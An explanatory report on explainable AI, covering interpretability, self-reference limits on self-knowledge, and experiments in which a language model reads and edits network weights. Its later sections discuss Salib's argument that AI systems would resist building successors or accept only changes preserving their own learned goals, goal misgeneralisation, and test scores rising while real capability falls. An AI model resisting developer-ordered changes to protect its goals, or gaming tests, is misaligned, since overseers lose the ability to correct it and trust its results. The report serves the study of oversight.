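# Whether AI systems, and the people who oversee them, need explanations in human terms

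## The question and the terms it needs

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to give reasons for what AI systems do. These reasons are needed because the most capable systems are neural networks, whose rules nobody writes by hand. Engineers choose a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. The resulting system works, but the engineers only partly understand how. Most of the field assumes that explanations are for people. It is much less clear whether an AI system would find the same explanations useful, or whether a system that could inspect its own workings would need explanations at all.

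### One decision, three readers

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score loan applicants for risk, and it refuses one applicant because her score is too high. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the parties around a machine learning system into six roles, and uses a loan as one of its test cases. It calls the applicant a decision-subject. She may want to contest the refusal, or to learn what she would have to change to get a lower risk score. The bank has a reason not to tell her everything, because an applicant who knew exactly how the scoring worked could game it.

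A financial regulator or an ombudsman has a different job, which Tomsett and colleagues call examining. Some examiners review past decisions, and others test what the system might do next. Both care about a single refusal mainly as a sample of how the network treats everybody. Laws such as the EU's AI Act increasingly require banks to be able to show how their systems treat people overall. Examiners act as overseers. Human oversight means people monitoring an AI system, judging what it does, and stopping or correcting it.

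The system itself is the least obvious reader of an explanation. *XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on business processes that run with little human involvement, lists it as a recipient alongside the loan customer and the auditor. According to the paper, the customer needs simple language about the outcome, the auditor needs audit trails and logs of which rules fired, and the system needs material for monitoring itself, diagnosing internal faults and reconfiguring. The techniques listed for the system are logs, symbolic reasoning and anomaly detection. If the bad score was a mistake, something has to find the part of the network that produced it, and the system could do this itself.

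Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 studies and distinguished a system that reasons about its own behaviour for its own use from one that explains its behaviour to somebody else. They think getting from one to the other often takes only minor adjustments. That is plausible for the systems they mostly considered, such as smart homes and autonomous ferries with explicit models of their own operation, but for a large neural network it is an important assumption.

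### Parameters, activations and concepts

A neural network is a long calculation. Its *parameters*, also called weights, are the numbers that training fixes and that determine what the network computes. Its *activations* are the temporary numbers that appear while it processes one input. A made-up unit from the bank's network shows the difference. Let the unit compute

max(0, 2.0 × debt − 1.5 × income),

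with debt and income both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For an applicant with debt of 0.9 and income of 0.4 the result is 1.2. For her neighbour, with debt of 0.2 and income of 0.8, the sum comes out negative and the result is 0. The 2.0 and the 1.5 are parameters and stay the same for everyone. The 1.2 and the 0 are activations, and they vanish when the next application comes in.

Real networks chain enormous numbers of these steps. In the language models behind chatbots, one standard block computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the list of incoming activations, σ is a simple function like the max above, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are parameters.

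We could label the made-up unit "too much debt for the income". That label is a *human concept*, a category that people already use or could learn to use. A network's categories need not be human concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts. It adds that a concept need not have any natural human description, so some concepts may not be understandable to humans.

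### What makes an explanation, and what makes it faithful

In this report, an *explanation* is a description of why a system behaves as it does that is shorter than the full computation and that somebody can use to answer questions about the system. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) tie understanding to compression, saying that we understand a set of observations when we have a more concise account from which we could reproduce them or predict new ones. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but doesn't help anyone understand it. Beyer and colleagues describe the same tension as one between comprehensibility and completeness. A complete explanation would report everything the system did, and every useful one is "wrong" in the sense that it leaves things out.

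A short, clear explanation can be false. The bank might summarise its network with the rule "refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income", and the rule might agree with the network on every application in the bank's files. But the network's scores might actually depend on the applicant's postcode, which happens to track debt in those files. The rule would then misdescribe how the network reaches its decisions, and would stop matching them once applications arrived from a town where postcode doesn't track debt.

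Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the two standards behavioural faithfulness and explanatory faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness also requires their steps to match, meaning that for inputs from a given distribution, the intermediate values the explanation predicts at each layer should be close to the model's actual activations. In this report, a *faithful explanation* is one that meets the stricter standard at least roughly, which the 40% rule does not.

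An explanation's faithfulness and its usefulness to a reader are separate qualities, and researchers measure them separately. Barez and colleagues propose testing faithfulness by changing parts of the network and checking whether the effects match the explanation. They propose testing usefulness by comparing how well people predict the model's behaviour with and without the explanation. They also complain that the field tends to show how understandable its outputs are and pays less attention to whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) warn in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that a false but convincing explanation produces unsupported confidence.

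An explanation can be faithful to the model without answering the question someone asked. So a developer and a regulator can study the same chart of influential inputs and disagree about whether it explains anything, as *Explanation for Whom?* observes. The refused applicant wants to know what she should do differently, and no list of activations, however accurate, answers that question.

### A field built around human readers

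Beyer and colleagues trace explainable AI (XAI) back to a 1994 flight simulation agent that could generate explanations, and the name to 2004. Definitions in the field have usually referred to people. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a review of the field, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or give meaning "in understandable terms to a human", and made the audience central to the subject. Madsen and colleagues define interpretability in nearly the same words. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) collects more recent definitions, many of which refer to helping people understand or say that users should trust a system to the right degree.

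*TIP* (2017) is a useful exception. It defines interpretability relative to a "target model", which would most obviously be a human, "but it doesn't have to be". If a target has expected error e on some task, a procedure is δ-interpretable for that target when it reduces the error to at most δ × e. Suppose a second credit model misjudges 20% of applicants, but only 10% once it receives information extracted from the bank's network. The extraction procedure is then 0.5-interpretable for the second model, whether or not any person could understand that information. The second model is a *machine reader*, an AI system that receives an explanation or a set of parameters and must use it.

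The methods mostly follow the human-centred definitions. One approach is to build a model that people can follow from the start, such as a small decision tree. The other, called "post-hoc", is to explain a finished model. Two popular post-hoc techniques are LIME, which varies the inputs slightly and fits a simple model to the changes in output, and SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Applied to the refused loan, either might report that debt counted most and length of employment second. Neither traces how the network got from the debt figure to the score. Beyer and colleagues deny that such rankings are explanations. Barez and colleagues note a more basic worry about methods that attribute outputs to inputs. Researchers have found that some of these methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, which casts doubt on whether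 they describe that model.

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a trained network. It too comes after training, but Barez and colleagues distinguish it by two conditions: the work must engage with the network's internals (activations, parameters or components), and it must support causal claims by intervening on them. In the bank's case, a researcher might find a pattern of activations that seems to stand for high debt, overwrite it with the pattern from a debt-free applicant, and rerun the rest of the calculation. If the risk score falls as predicted, the network probably uses the pattern as a measure of debt. If the score doesn't move, the label may be wrong, or the network may reach the same result another way.

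Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a mechanistic explanation should refer to real parts of the network, run from cause to effect without gaps, and be open to refutation. None of these conditions refers to a human reader. But Barez and colleagues describe the field's methods as "largely human-centric", meaning that researchers want an understanding that people can interpret and reason about, in the form of sentences, plots or lists of words.

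### The argument in steps

If explanations are short because their readers are limited, a reader with different limits might need different explanations, or none. This idea leads to a four-step argument.

1. The complete account of why a network produced an output is the computation itself: the parameters, the input, and the activations that follow from them.
2. People cannot take in that account, so they need a shorter one, in concepts they have or could learn.
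3. A system with access to its own parameters might not have that limit.
4. So the need for explanations in human concepts may belong to people and not to the system.

The opening step relies on a kind of access peculiar to neural networks. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers who have a network's parameters can observe every number exactly, repeat any run perfectly and intervene wherever they like. A biologist studying a cell, by contrast, has only partial measurements.

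A person reading one parameter per second without sleep would need about 285 years to get through a language model with nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Rewriting the network in a friendlier notation doesn't help much. In principle, any network can be converted into a huge decision tree of "if" statements, but *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that the result would be human-readable without being human-understandable.

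The argument depends mostly on the step about the system, which is qualified with "might". *Parameter access* means a system's ability to represent and consult its own parameters. Every network runs on its parameters, but that doesn't give it parameter access, much as people think with neurons they cannot inspect. Parameter access also differs from a model's ability to report on its internal states, which is studied in research on introspection. A commenter on the LessWrong post *machine learning could be fundamentally unexplainable* raised a two-system version of the question, asking whether an advanced AI that could observe all the weights and activity of another could tell when the other was lying, or identify its real goal.

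### Four claims inside the argument

People drawn to the conclusion may have any of four claims in mind, and each claim needs its own evidence.

The boldest claim is that a system with access to its own parameters needs no explanation of itself. On this view, an explanation is a shorter substitute for the full computation, and whoever has the original can do without the substitute. This is hard to assess because human researchers already have the original in one sense. They hold every parameter and yet, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's words, "we do not understand the system". Whether the claim holds depends on why. Human readers may just be too slow and forgetful, or having all the parameters may never be enough for any reader to know how the system will behave in a new situation, in which case the claim fails.

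A more modest claim is that the system does need explanations, but not in human concepts. A network searching for the fault behind one bad credit score might well gain from a compressed account of its own workings, which could use categories unknown to any banker. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to take this claim seriously. They argue that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and goals. Their interpreters are human, but the reasoning also applies to a machine. This claim is a rival to the bold one, not a weaker form of it, because it accepts that the system needs explanations.

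A separate claim is that human oversight needs explanations in human concepts. This claim doesn't depend directly on whether a system can access its own parameters. Even if the bank's network could read all of its own parameters, the regulator would understand it no better than before. A way of overseeing systems that doesn't rely on human understanding could undermine the claim. Barez and colleagues ask whether we would still need to understand a system's mechanism if we could guarantee its safety by some other route. They report that the AI safety community has not agreed on whether better training will reduce that need.

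The remaining claim is that people can get faithful explanations in human concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat a version of it as a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They think mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless the conjecture is true. Barez and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that some meaningful computations inside networks may have no faithful description in natural language.

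The gap between needing an explanation and being able to get one is widest for the overseer. The regulator may be unable to do her job without an explanation she understands, and the network's real reasons for refusing the loan may not fit any concepts she has or could acquire. The network's access to its own parameters would then not help her unless it came with some way to check what the network did with them.

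## What a system would learn from having its own parameters

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that a system can hold a complete description of itself. Such a description might seem to require a description of the description, then a description of that one, and so on without end. If this regress were unavoidable, no system could have full access to its own parameters, and the argument for doing without explanations would fail.

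### How a program can contain its own code

The trick works in ordinary English. Take this instruction:

> Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the instruction itself, including the quotation marks. The quoted phrase describes only the unquoted half. It doesn't need to describe the quoted half, because the person following the instruction rebuilds that half by copying the phrase and adding quotation marks.

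Programmers call a program that prints its own code this way a quine. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, compare quines to the self-reproducing machine that John von Neumann designed in the late 1940s. One part of that machine copies a blueprint without interpreting it. Another part follows the blueprint to build a new machine, which then receives the copy.

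Kleene's recursion theorem covers much more than printing. Number every possible program, and write φₑ for the function that program number e computes. Let f be any computable procedure that turns each program number into another program number and always finishes. The theorem guarantees that there is some e for which

φₑ = φ₍f(e)₎.

If we choose f so that program f(e) does some job with the text of program e, then by the theorem there is a program that does that job with its own text. The job could be printing the text, counting its lines or simulating it. Zhang and colleagues construct a program that simulates its own first T steps. Without that limit, the program would simulate a copy of itself simulating another copy, and so on, and would never finish.

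All this concerns what programs can do in principle. As Zhang and colleagues stress, it doesn't show that any existing language model does it.

### Storing parameters and using them

A system's parameters are easy to store, since a trillion of them at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Using them as data in a computation is harder. While a network processes an input, its parameters multiply the activations but don't appear among them, so later layers can't take them as input. In this respect they resemble the unquoted half of the instruction above. Parameter access would require them to appear as data too, like the quoted half.

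A language model takes in data through its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. Zhang and colleagues note that a deployed model's parameters are orders of magnitude larger than its window. Even if each parameter took up one token (a word or piece of a word), a trillion parameters would fill a million-token window a million times. Zhang and colleagues also find no established evidence that such models can read or control their own parameters.

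An agent, meaning a language model wrapped in code that lets it use tools, might get around this. With permission, it could open the file that holds its weights and write a program to search them. But it would then be reasoning about the search results, not the whole file. Some agents already rewrite themselves, though usually only in part. Gödel Agent, for example, changes the code around its language model but not the model itself.

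Zhang and colleagues think a self-description can be adequate without copying every weight, as long as the system can recover the relevant structure from it. A very small network shows what a shorter description can offer that the full list of weights doesn't.

### A network small enough to read in full

Let a network have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = relu(x₂ − x₁)

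Here relu(z) means max(0, z), the function that the bank's made-up debt unit used. The output is y = h₁ + h₂. On the input (3, 5), h₁ is relu(−2) = 0 and h₂ is relu(2) = 2, so the output is 2. On (5, 3), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, so the output is again 2. For any pair, one unit gives the distance between the numbers and the other gives 0, so the network computes that distance.

If we double the input weights of h₁ and halve its output weight, then on (5, 3) h₁ becomes relu(10 − 6) = 4 and contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2, as before. Its contribution stays the same on every input, because relu(2z) = 2 × relu(z).

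| Network | Input weights of h₁ | Input weights of h₂ | Output weights | Output on (3, 5) | Output on (5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rescaled | 2, −2 | −1, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 2 | 2 |

The list of parameters has changed, but it still computes the same function. Any positive factor would work as well as 2, so infinitely many lists compute this distance. A reader who compared the networks number by number would find differences that don't affect what the networks compute. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, made the same point about large networks in a 2023 public debate, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. Many settings of the parameters implement the same function, so the raw number of parameters overstates how complicated the function is.

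The short description "the distance between x₁ and x₂" shows at once that the output is zero exactly when the inputs are equal. Someone who could only run the network might try (1, 1), (2, 2) and a million other pairs and correctly guess this, but no finite number of runs could prove it, because infinitely many pairs of real numbers would remain untested.

On a real computer, each input can also take only finitely many values. Two 16-bit inputs have about 4.3 billion possible combinations, and a computer could try them all. A hundred such inputs have 2¹⁶⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many for any computer to try.

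A reader can answer the question by reasoning about the parameters. Neither unit can be negative, so the output is zero only if both units are zero. That requires x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0, so the inputs must be equal. This reasoning is a separate step from running the network, and it produces a shorter account of the network. A system with its own parameters has everything it needs to derive such an account, but having the parameters doesn't mean it already has the account.

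A system could also use its parameters to calculate averages. If both inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the average distance between them is exactly 2/√π, or about 1.13, whereas repeated runs only approach that figure. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes an algorithm that uses a larger network's weights to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs. Across randomly chosen weights, the algorithm is more efficient than sampling.

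### Limits that apply to every reader

The reasoning about zero was short because the network had only two hidden units. Each relu unit either passes its value on or outputs 0, so a network with n of them can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and a careful reader may have to consider each. A proof in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) implies that there is probably no general shortcut.

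They considered whether any input to a given relu network satisfies a set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. The bank, for example, might ask whether any applicant with debt below 0.1 could get a risk score above 0.9. Checking a proposed input is easy, since it takes one run of the network. Deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

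The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be 1 for conditions that hold and 0 for the others. A single relu unit can then compute

1 − relu(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if it isn't. Add up the results for all n clauses, and ask whether the total can ever be n. The answer is yes exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for answering every question about networks would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

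The proof applies no matter who reads the parameters, so a system that examined its own would face the same combinations of units as an outside observer.

This is a limit on the worst case, and many real cases are easier. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 prototype networks for preventing collisions between unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 relu units, so there were up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The method still proved several properties, including that a network would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close and on a collision course, because many units turned out not to affect the property being checked. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to the convolutional networks common in image recognition, likewise reports that splitting the problem into cases is often unnecessary. These networks are tiny compared with a language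 model, however.

A computer could still eventually answer every such question. A relu network finishes after a fixed number of steps, and *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) notes that verifying one is decidable. Programs in general don't have this guarantee. Henry Rice proved that no procedure that always finishes can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. This matters for agents that run in loops and write their own code, because they are closer to arbitrary programs than to a single pass through a network.

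*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses Kleene's theorem to show that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it outputs 1. Suppose there were a checker that always finished and gave the right answer. By Kleene's theorem, we can write a program that obtains its own code, runs the checker on it, and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program outputs 0 if the checker decides that it outputs 1, and outputs 1 otherwise, so the checker is wrong either way. This limits what any program can work out from code.

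The limit disappears if the question is only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, because a simulation can answer that. But if a system needs T steps to reach a decision, simulating those steps exactly takes about as long, so the prediction arrives no sooner than the decision would have. Simulating one imagined situation this way may be worthwhile, but simulating a billion takes as much computation as actually facing them. A forecast that uses less computation has to leave something out, so it has to rely on a shorter account of the system.

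### Hidden algorithms

A short explanation may exist but be too hard to find. The ARC researcher points out that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which means rewriting a program to make its workings unreadable without changing its behaviour. As the researcher describes it, no efficient reader could learn more from the obfuscated code than from its inputs and outputs, even if the code were a neural network.

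The formal guarantee is a little weaker. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient reader can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers have proved that the stronger description can't be met for some programs. But the weaker guarantee still implies that obfuscated code reveals no more than the least revealing program with the original's size and behaviour.

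A system trying to understand its own parameters would face the same obstacle as anyone else. If someone had obfuscated them, the system could have every number and compute with them correctly, yet have no feasible way to recover the algorithm they implement. ARC proposes to avoid this problem by watching the network during training and recording each new structure as it forms. If that is necessary, an engineer who watched the training could know more about the algorithm than a system that had only its final parameters.

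Ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything, though, and Bushnaq gives a reason for optimism. A network with more parameters than training examples could have memorised the examples. If it works on new data, learning theory implies that the function it found is in some sense simple, and so has a description shorter than the list of weights. Bushnaq contrasts this with fitting a polynomial of degree 175 billion to text from the internet, which would amount to a lookup table and fail on anything new.

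His opponent in the debate, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, doubted that the short descriptions would cover much. He argued that strong chess players memorise many endgames, and a chess network might do the same without using any compact rule. He also cited work on how the language model GPT-2 chooses between the names "John" and "Mary" when finishing a sentence. The researchers' account of this small task was huge, yet it didn't explain all of the model's performance. Bushnaq replied that memorised facts are like a database, which a reader can set aside, and that researchers' accounts are unwieldy because they divide networks into neurons, which he considered the wrong unit.

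Bushnaq's argument is good evidence that a short description exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could find the description or use it. The ARC researcher gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network. The rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed specify AlphaZero completely. This description is very short, but it is of little use as an explanation, because using it to find out how AlphaZero would respond to a given position would require repeating the entire training.

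### What a system would use explanations for

Suppose the output weight of h₁ in the two-unit network is wrongly set to 0. The network still gives 2 on (3, 5), but it gives 0 on (5, 3). A full record of the faulty run reads h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0, y = 0. Every number in the record is accurate, and only a reader who knows that the output should be a distance can see that something is wrong. That description also helps locate the fault, since h₁ handles cases where x₁ is larger.

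The bank's network would face the same problem on a larger scale if it searched for the cause of one bad credit score. Every parameter may have contributed to the score. To repair itself, the network would have to find the few parameters it could change to correct the score without spoiling its other decisions.

But debugging doesn't always require an explanation. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts all the parameters to reduce the error, and it would probably fix the broken distance network after a few examples. Someone has to supply the correct answers, though, and there is no assurance that the network will work on inputs unlike the examples. A system could therefore repair itself without understanding how it works if correct answers are plentiful and unexpected errors do little harm.

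Planning is harder without some self-understanding. A system that decides today to leave part of a task for next week is relying on how it will behave then. It can't foresee each step of its later reasoning, because that would mean doing the reasoning now. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes the usual solution, which is to plan in some detail and trust one's future self with the rest. That trust needs a basis, such as the general fact that the system is reliable on this kind of task. That fact is a summary, and no single parameter contains it.

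### Changing itself without changing its goals

The most demanding use arises when a system can modify itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that such a system would have the same problem with its improved version that people have with advanced AI. A more capable successor might not share its goals, and might act against it. Salib writes about what AI systems fear and want, but he means only that they would act as if they had fears and wants.

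Salib argues that a system may not solve this problem by giving its successor the same objective, because a trained system may not pursue its training objective at all. The objective is the formula that scored the system's behaviour during training, and it is ordinary code, easy to find and copy. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded a system for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so picking up every key helped it earn rewards. The system learned to pursue keys for their own sake, and when the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest.

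Two systems trained on the same objective can therefore learn different goals. In Salib's example, a system trained to make paper clips learns to value bending metal. Its successor discovers that casting clips is faster and learns to value casting instead. The successor is better at the training objective but a disaster according to the original system's values.

To pass on its actual goals, the system would have to know what they are. Salib says that those goals are spread "chaotically across billions of parameters", and that the system could bind a successor to them only after fully interpreting them. The system could copy all its parameters exactly and would still have to do interpretability research on itself. This is the most direct argument in the literature against the idea that access to parameters makes explanation unnecessary.

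From this, Salib predicts that progress would pause once AI systems reached roughly human ability, at least if the systems could decide. He argues that a system would find it easier to see the danger than to improve itself, and that making an improved successor safe would be hardest. The prediction draws on real experiments on misplaced goals, but it also rests on several further assumptions and is open to objections.

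A system could improve itself without changing its goals, by making more copies of itself or running on faster chips. Salib answers that if the goal refers to the system itself, as in "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy becomes a competitor. Salib adds that a large speed-up might change which goals emerge. The answer is reasonable for copies but weak for modest speed-ups, because the same parameters would produce the same outputs sooner.

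A system might also modify itself in small, reversible steps, keeping a backup and testing each change, which would catch many errors. But if a change altered its goals, the system would judge the result by the new goals and might see nothing to reverse. Something outside the modified part would have to judge the change by the old goals.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, argues, contrary to Salib, that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, since greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. But the routes it suggests also depend on self-understanding. A system might learn to understand and edit its own messy weights, or it might design a more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. A system's reluctance may not matter much if developers order the changes.

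### Why a proof is hard to get

Even a system that knows its goals has to decide whether its successor will pursue them. It can't decide by predicting the successor's every action, since the successor is supposed to be cleverer. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call the trust this requires Vingean reflection. *Embedded Agency* describes it as trusting a future self to apply its intelligence to one's goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in 2013 under the name "tiling agents". LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that an agent tiles if it creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which does the same in turn, in a repeating pattern.

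In the standard model, an agent reasons in a formal logical system T, and its successor also uses T and acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. To approve the successor in advance, the agent needs the general principle that whatever T proves safe is safe. So T would have to prove, for each relevant statement P, "if T proves P, then P is true".

Löb's theorem prevents a consistent agent from giving a blanket endorsement to the reasoning of a successor that uses the same formal system, T. By the theorem, if T proves □P → P, where □P means "T proves P", then T already proves P. If T could prove that its own proofs are always correct, it would prove □P → P for every P, including falsehoods such as 0 = 1. It would then prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. This limit is called the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013)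 notes that the agent can't even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it already uses.

The obstacle remains even if the agent in this model knows its own code and its successor's perfectly and the two are identical. The agent still lacks a justified general statement about what the code will do.

Agents that trust their future selves without demanding justification can put off a task forever, because each day it seems safe to leave the task until the next. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* shows that naive designs in one formal model run into either this procrastination paradox or the Löbian obstacle, which blocks even obviously safe rewrites.

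Researchers have found partial solutions. The 2013 paper on paradoxes suggests, among other things, limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two replacements that stay consistent. According to *Embedded Agency*, the results on Vingean reflection so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one. *Understanding Trust*, a later paper by Abram Demski, continues this work partly because he expects powerful AI systems to be able to access and modify their own source code or weights.

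One objection is that engineers routinely replace software on the strength of tests, without demanding proof. Zhang and colleagues report that existing self-improving systems also rely on tests. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the original design for a self-rewriting program, would change its code only after proving that the change helped, but its practical successors use statistical estimates and benchmark scores instead. Moser and colleagues add that insisting on proof is wasteful, because any fixed proof-checking rule rejects infinitely many improvements.

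So a system could perhaps modify itself safely by testing, with no explanation of what the changes do. Moser and colleagues show how this can go wrong even when no one is trying to cheat. A program might solve ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test's time limit, so that it scores 0. Each update passes the test because it makes one task fast enough to count, but it also causes another to fail altogether. After five updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from ten to five.

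A reader with a correct description of the updates would have seen the loss straight away. A tester with a longer time limit would have too, and Moser and colleagues recommend that remedy. So tests and explanations can substitute for each other to some extent, but only if somebody thinks to run the right test. A description of what an update does can suggest which test to run.

### Whether the abstractions have to be human ones

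If the question is what a system outputs on one particular input, the system can run itself and needs no explanation. Questions about every possible input, or about what a change would do, are different. Running through the cases is too slow, so the system has to test a sample and take its chances, or else find a shorter account. This is a reason to expect a capable system to use abstractions of itself wherever useful ones exist. (Whether a reader with no limits at all would miss anything by skipping them is the question behind Daniel Dennett's story of the Martians.)

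The abstractions need not be human concepts. Reluplex determines which units it can ignore by manipulating bounds and equations, without using a concept like "collision". Bushnaq expects the true description of a language model to consist of algorithms that perhaps nobody has seen before. He compares current research to inspecting the transistors in a laptop and asking which one is the Safari transistor. Salib warns that his paper-clip systems are simplified, and that the goals a real system learned would be unlikely to look so coherent to people. The distance network has a neat human description only because the example was designed to have one.

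But these arguments show only that a system could do without human concepts, not that it would be better off without them. Human categories may often be the most efficient ones available to a model trained on human writing, depending on how much its concepts overlap with ours.

Human concepts can also enter through the question being investigated, whether a person or a system is investigating it. Suppose the bank gives its network a rule never to penalise applicants for where they live. Before changing its own parameters, the network would have to check that the new version still followed the rule. It could use any notation, but something in that notation would have to pick out the same thing as "where they live", or it would be checking a different rule. This constraint applies to any system that has to keep to rules people gave it, even if no person ever reads its working, but not to one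 that aims only to preserve its own learned goals, like the system Salib describes.

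## How well AI systems read the parameters of models

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems can work out what a network does from its parameters. In most experiments, one model reads the parameters of a much smaller one, because that task is easier to design and grade. Current systems succeed at some surprisingly hard versions of the task but fail at others that would matter more to an overseer.

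### Naming a game from a list of numbers

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could read and write the weights of neural networks directly. In weight-space programming, as the paper calls it, a general-purpose language model reasons about what each part of a network computes, or should compute, and changes the weights accordingly, without running a training procedure.

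For the simplest reading test, the researchers trained four small networks to play grid versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. They pasted each network's weights into a prompt as text and asked Astra which game the network had learned. Astra, which could not run code or use a calculator, named all four games correctly. It gave 99% confidence in its answer for the Breakout network, which has 17,253 weights.

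Goedecke (2026) explains in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* why the task is less mysterious than it sounds. Each network receives five numbers for every square of a 10-by-10 board, covering the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. These 500 inputs feed 32 units in the first layer, so 16,000 of the weights attach directly to a square on the board. For each kind of input, a reader can combine the 32 weights at each square into one measure of size and map the results. In the Breakout network, the large weights for the agent lie along the bottom row, where the paddle moves. The prompt labelled the five kinds of input, so Astra knew which map showed the agent. Goedecke thinks a person who saw the maps would recognise at least three of the games.

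Astra still had to build something like those maps without a calculator, which Goedecke calls "superhuman mental mathematics, not superhuman AI research". It has a similar ability with pictures. Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, gave Astra a text file of an image's raw colour values, without the image's width, and it correctly guessed that the picture was the jack of spades. The game test does not need a frontier model. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, ran the prompts on a 17-gigabyte model at home. The model recognised Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout with 72% to 88% confidence, and took about an hour for each game.

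Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, sorted the MIT team's eight experiments by the strength of their evidence and put the naming tests among the weaker ones. In these tests, Astra named the four games and the shapes that three image-generating networks drew. The final weights of the image networks connect directly to pixels, so they look rather like the shapes. In both tests, the answer was at an edge of the network, next to inputs or outputs that are easy to interpret.

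In another experiment, the researchers removed the input and output layers from three small language models, let Astra analyse the rest with Python, and asked it which language each model had learned. Astra answered correctly in all six attempts, though its confidence was between 0.48 and 0.62 with three candidate languages. It also identified the components that copy earlier text, and its list exactly matched the components found by measurement. Maier notes that Astra found them with a method that human interpretability researchers had already published.

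Astra failed at the task closest to an overseer's job, which was to identify which of two small language models was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. With all the weights and Python, Astra failed in all four attempts. It then got all three pairs right when it could see the models' attention patterns, which record how much a model draws on each earlier word, for texts that it chose. Attention patterns are activations, so Astra was then observing the models as they ran. Random guessing would also get all three pairs right one time in eight.

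### Repairing networks

Repairing a network is a harder test than naming its task, which doesn't require knowing how the network performs it. One of the MIT team's networks drove a simulated car that had to back up before jumping over a strip, and it failed in all 256 attempts. Astra received the weights and a recording of one failure, again with no tools. It changed 3.5% of the weights, about 6,000 numbers, in a single edit, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Maier considers the measurement solid, although it covers only one task and one edit. This is the study's best evidence that a language model can read weights well enough to act on them.

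Astra also wrote networks from scratch. Its Breakout player averaged 517 points, compared with 25 for a network the researchers had trained for 500 million steps, although trained networks beat it at two other games. As Maier points out, Astra designed a simple program (work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there) and translated it into weights. This takes skill, but it doesn't require understanding weights produced by training.

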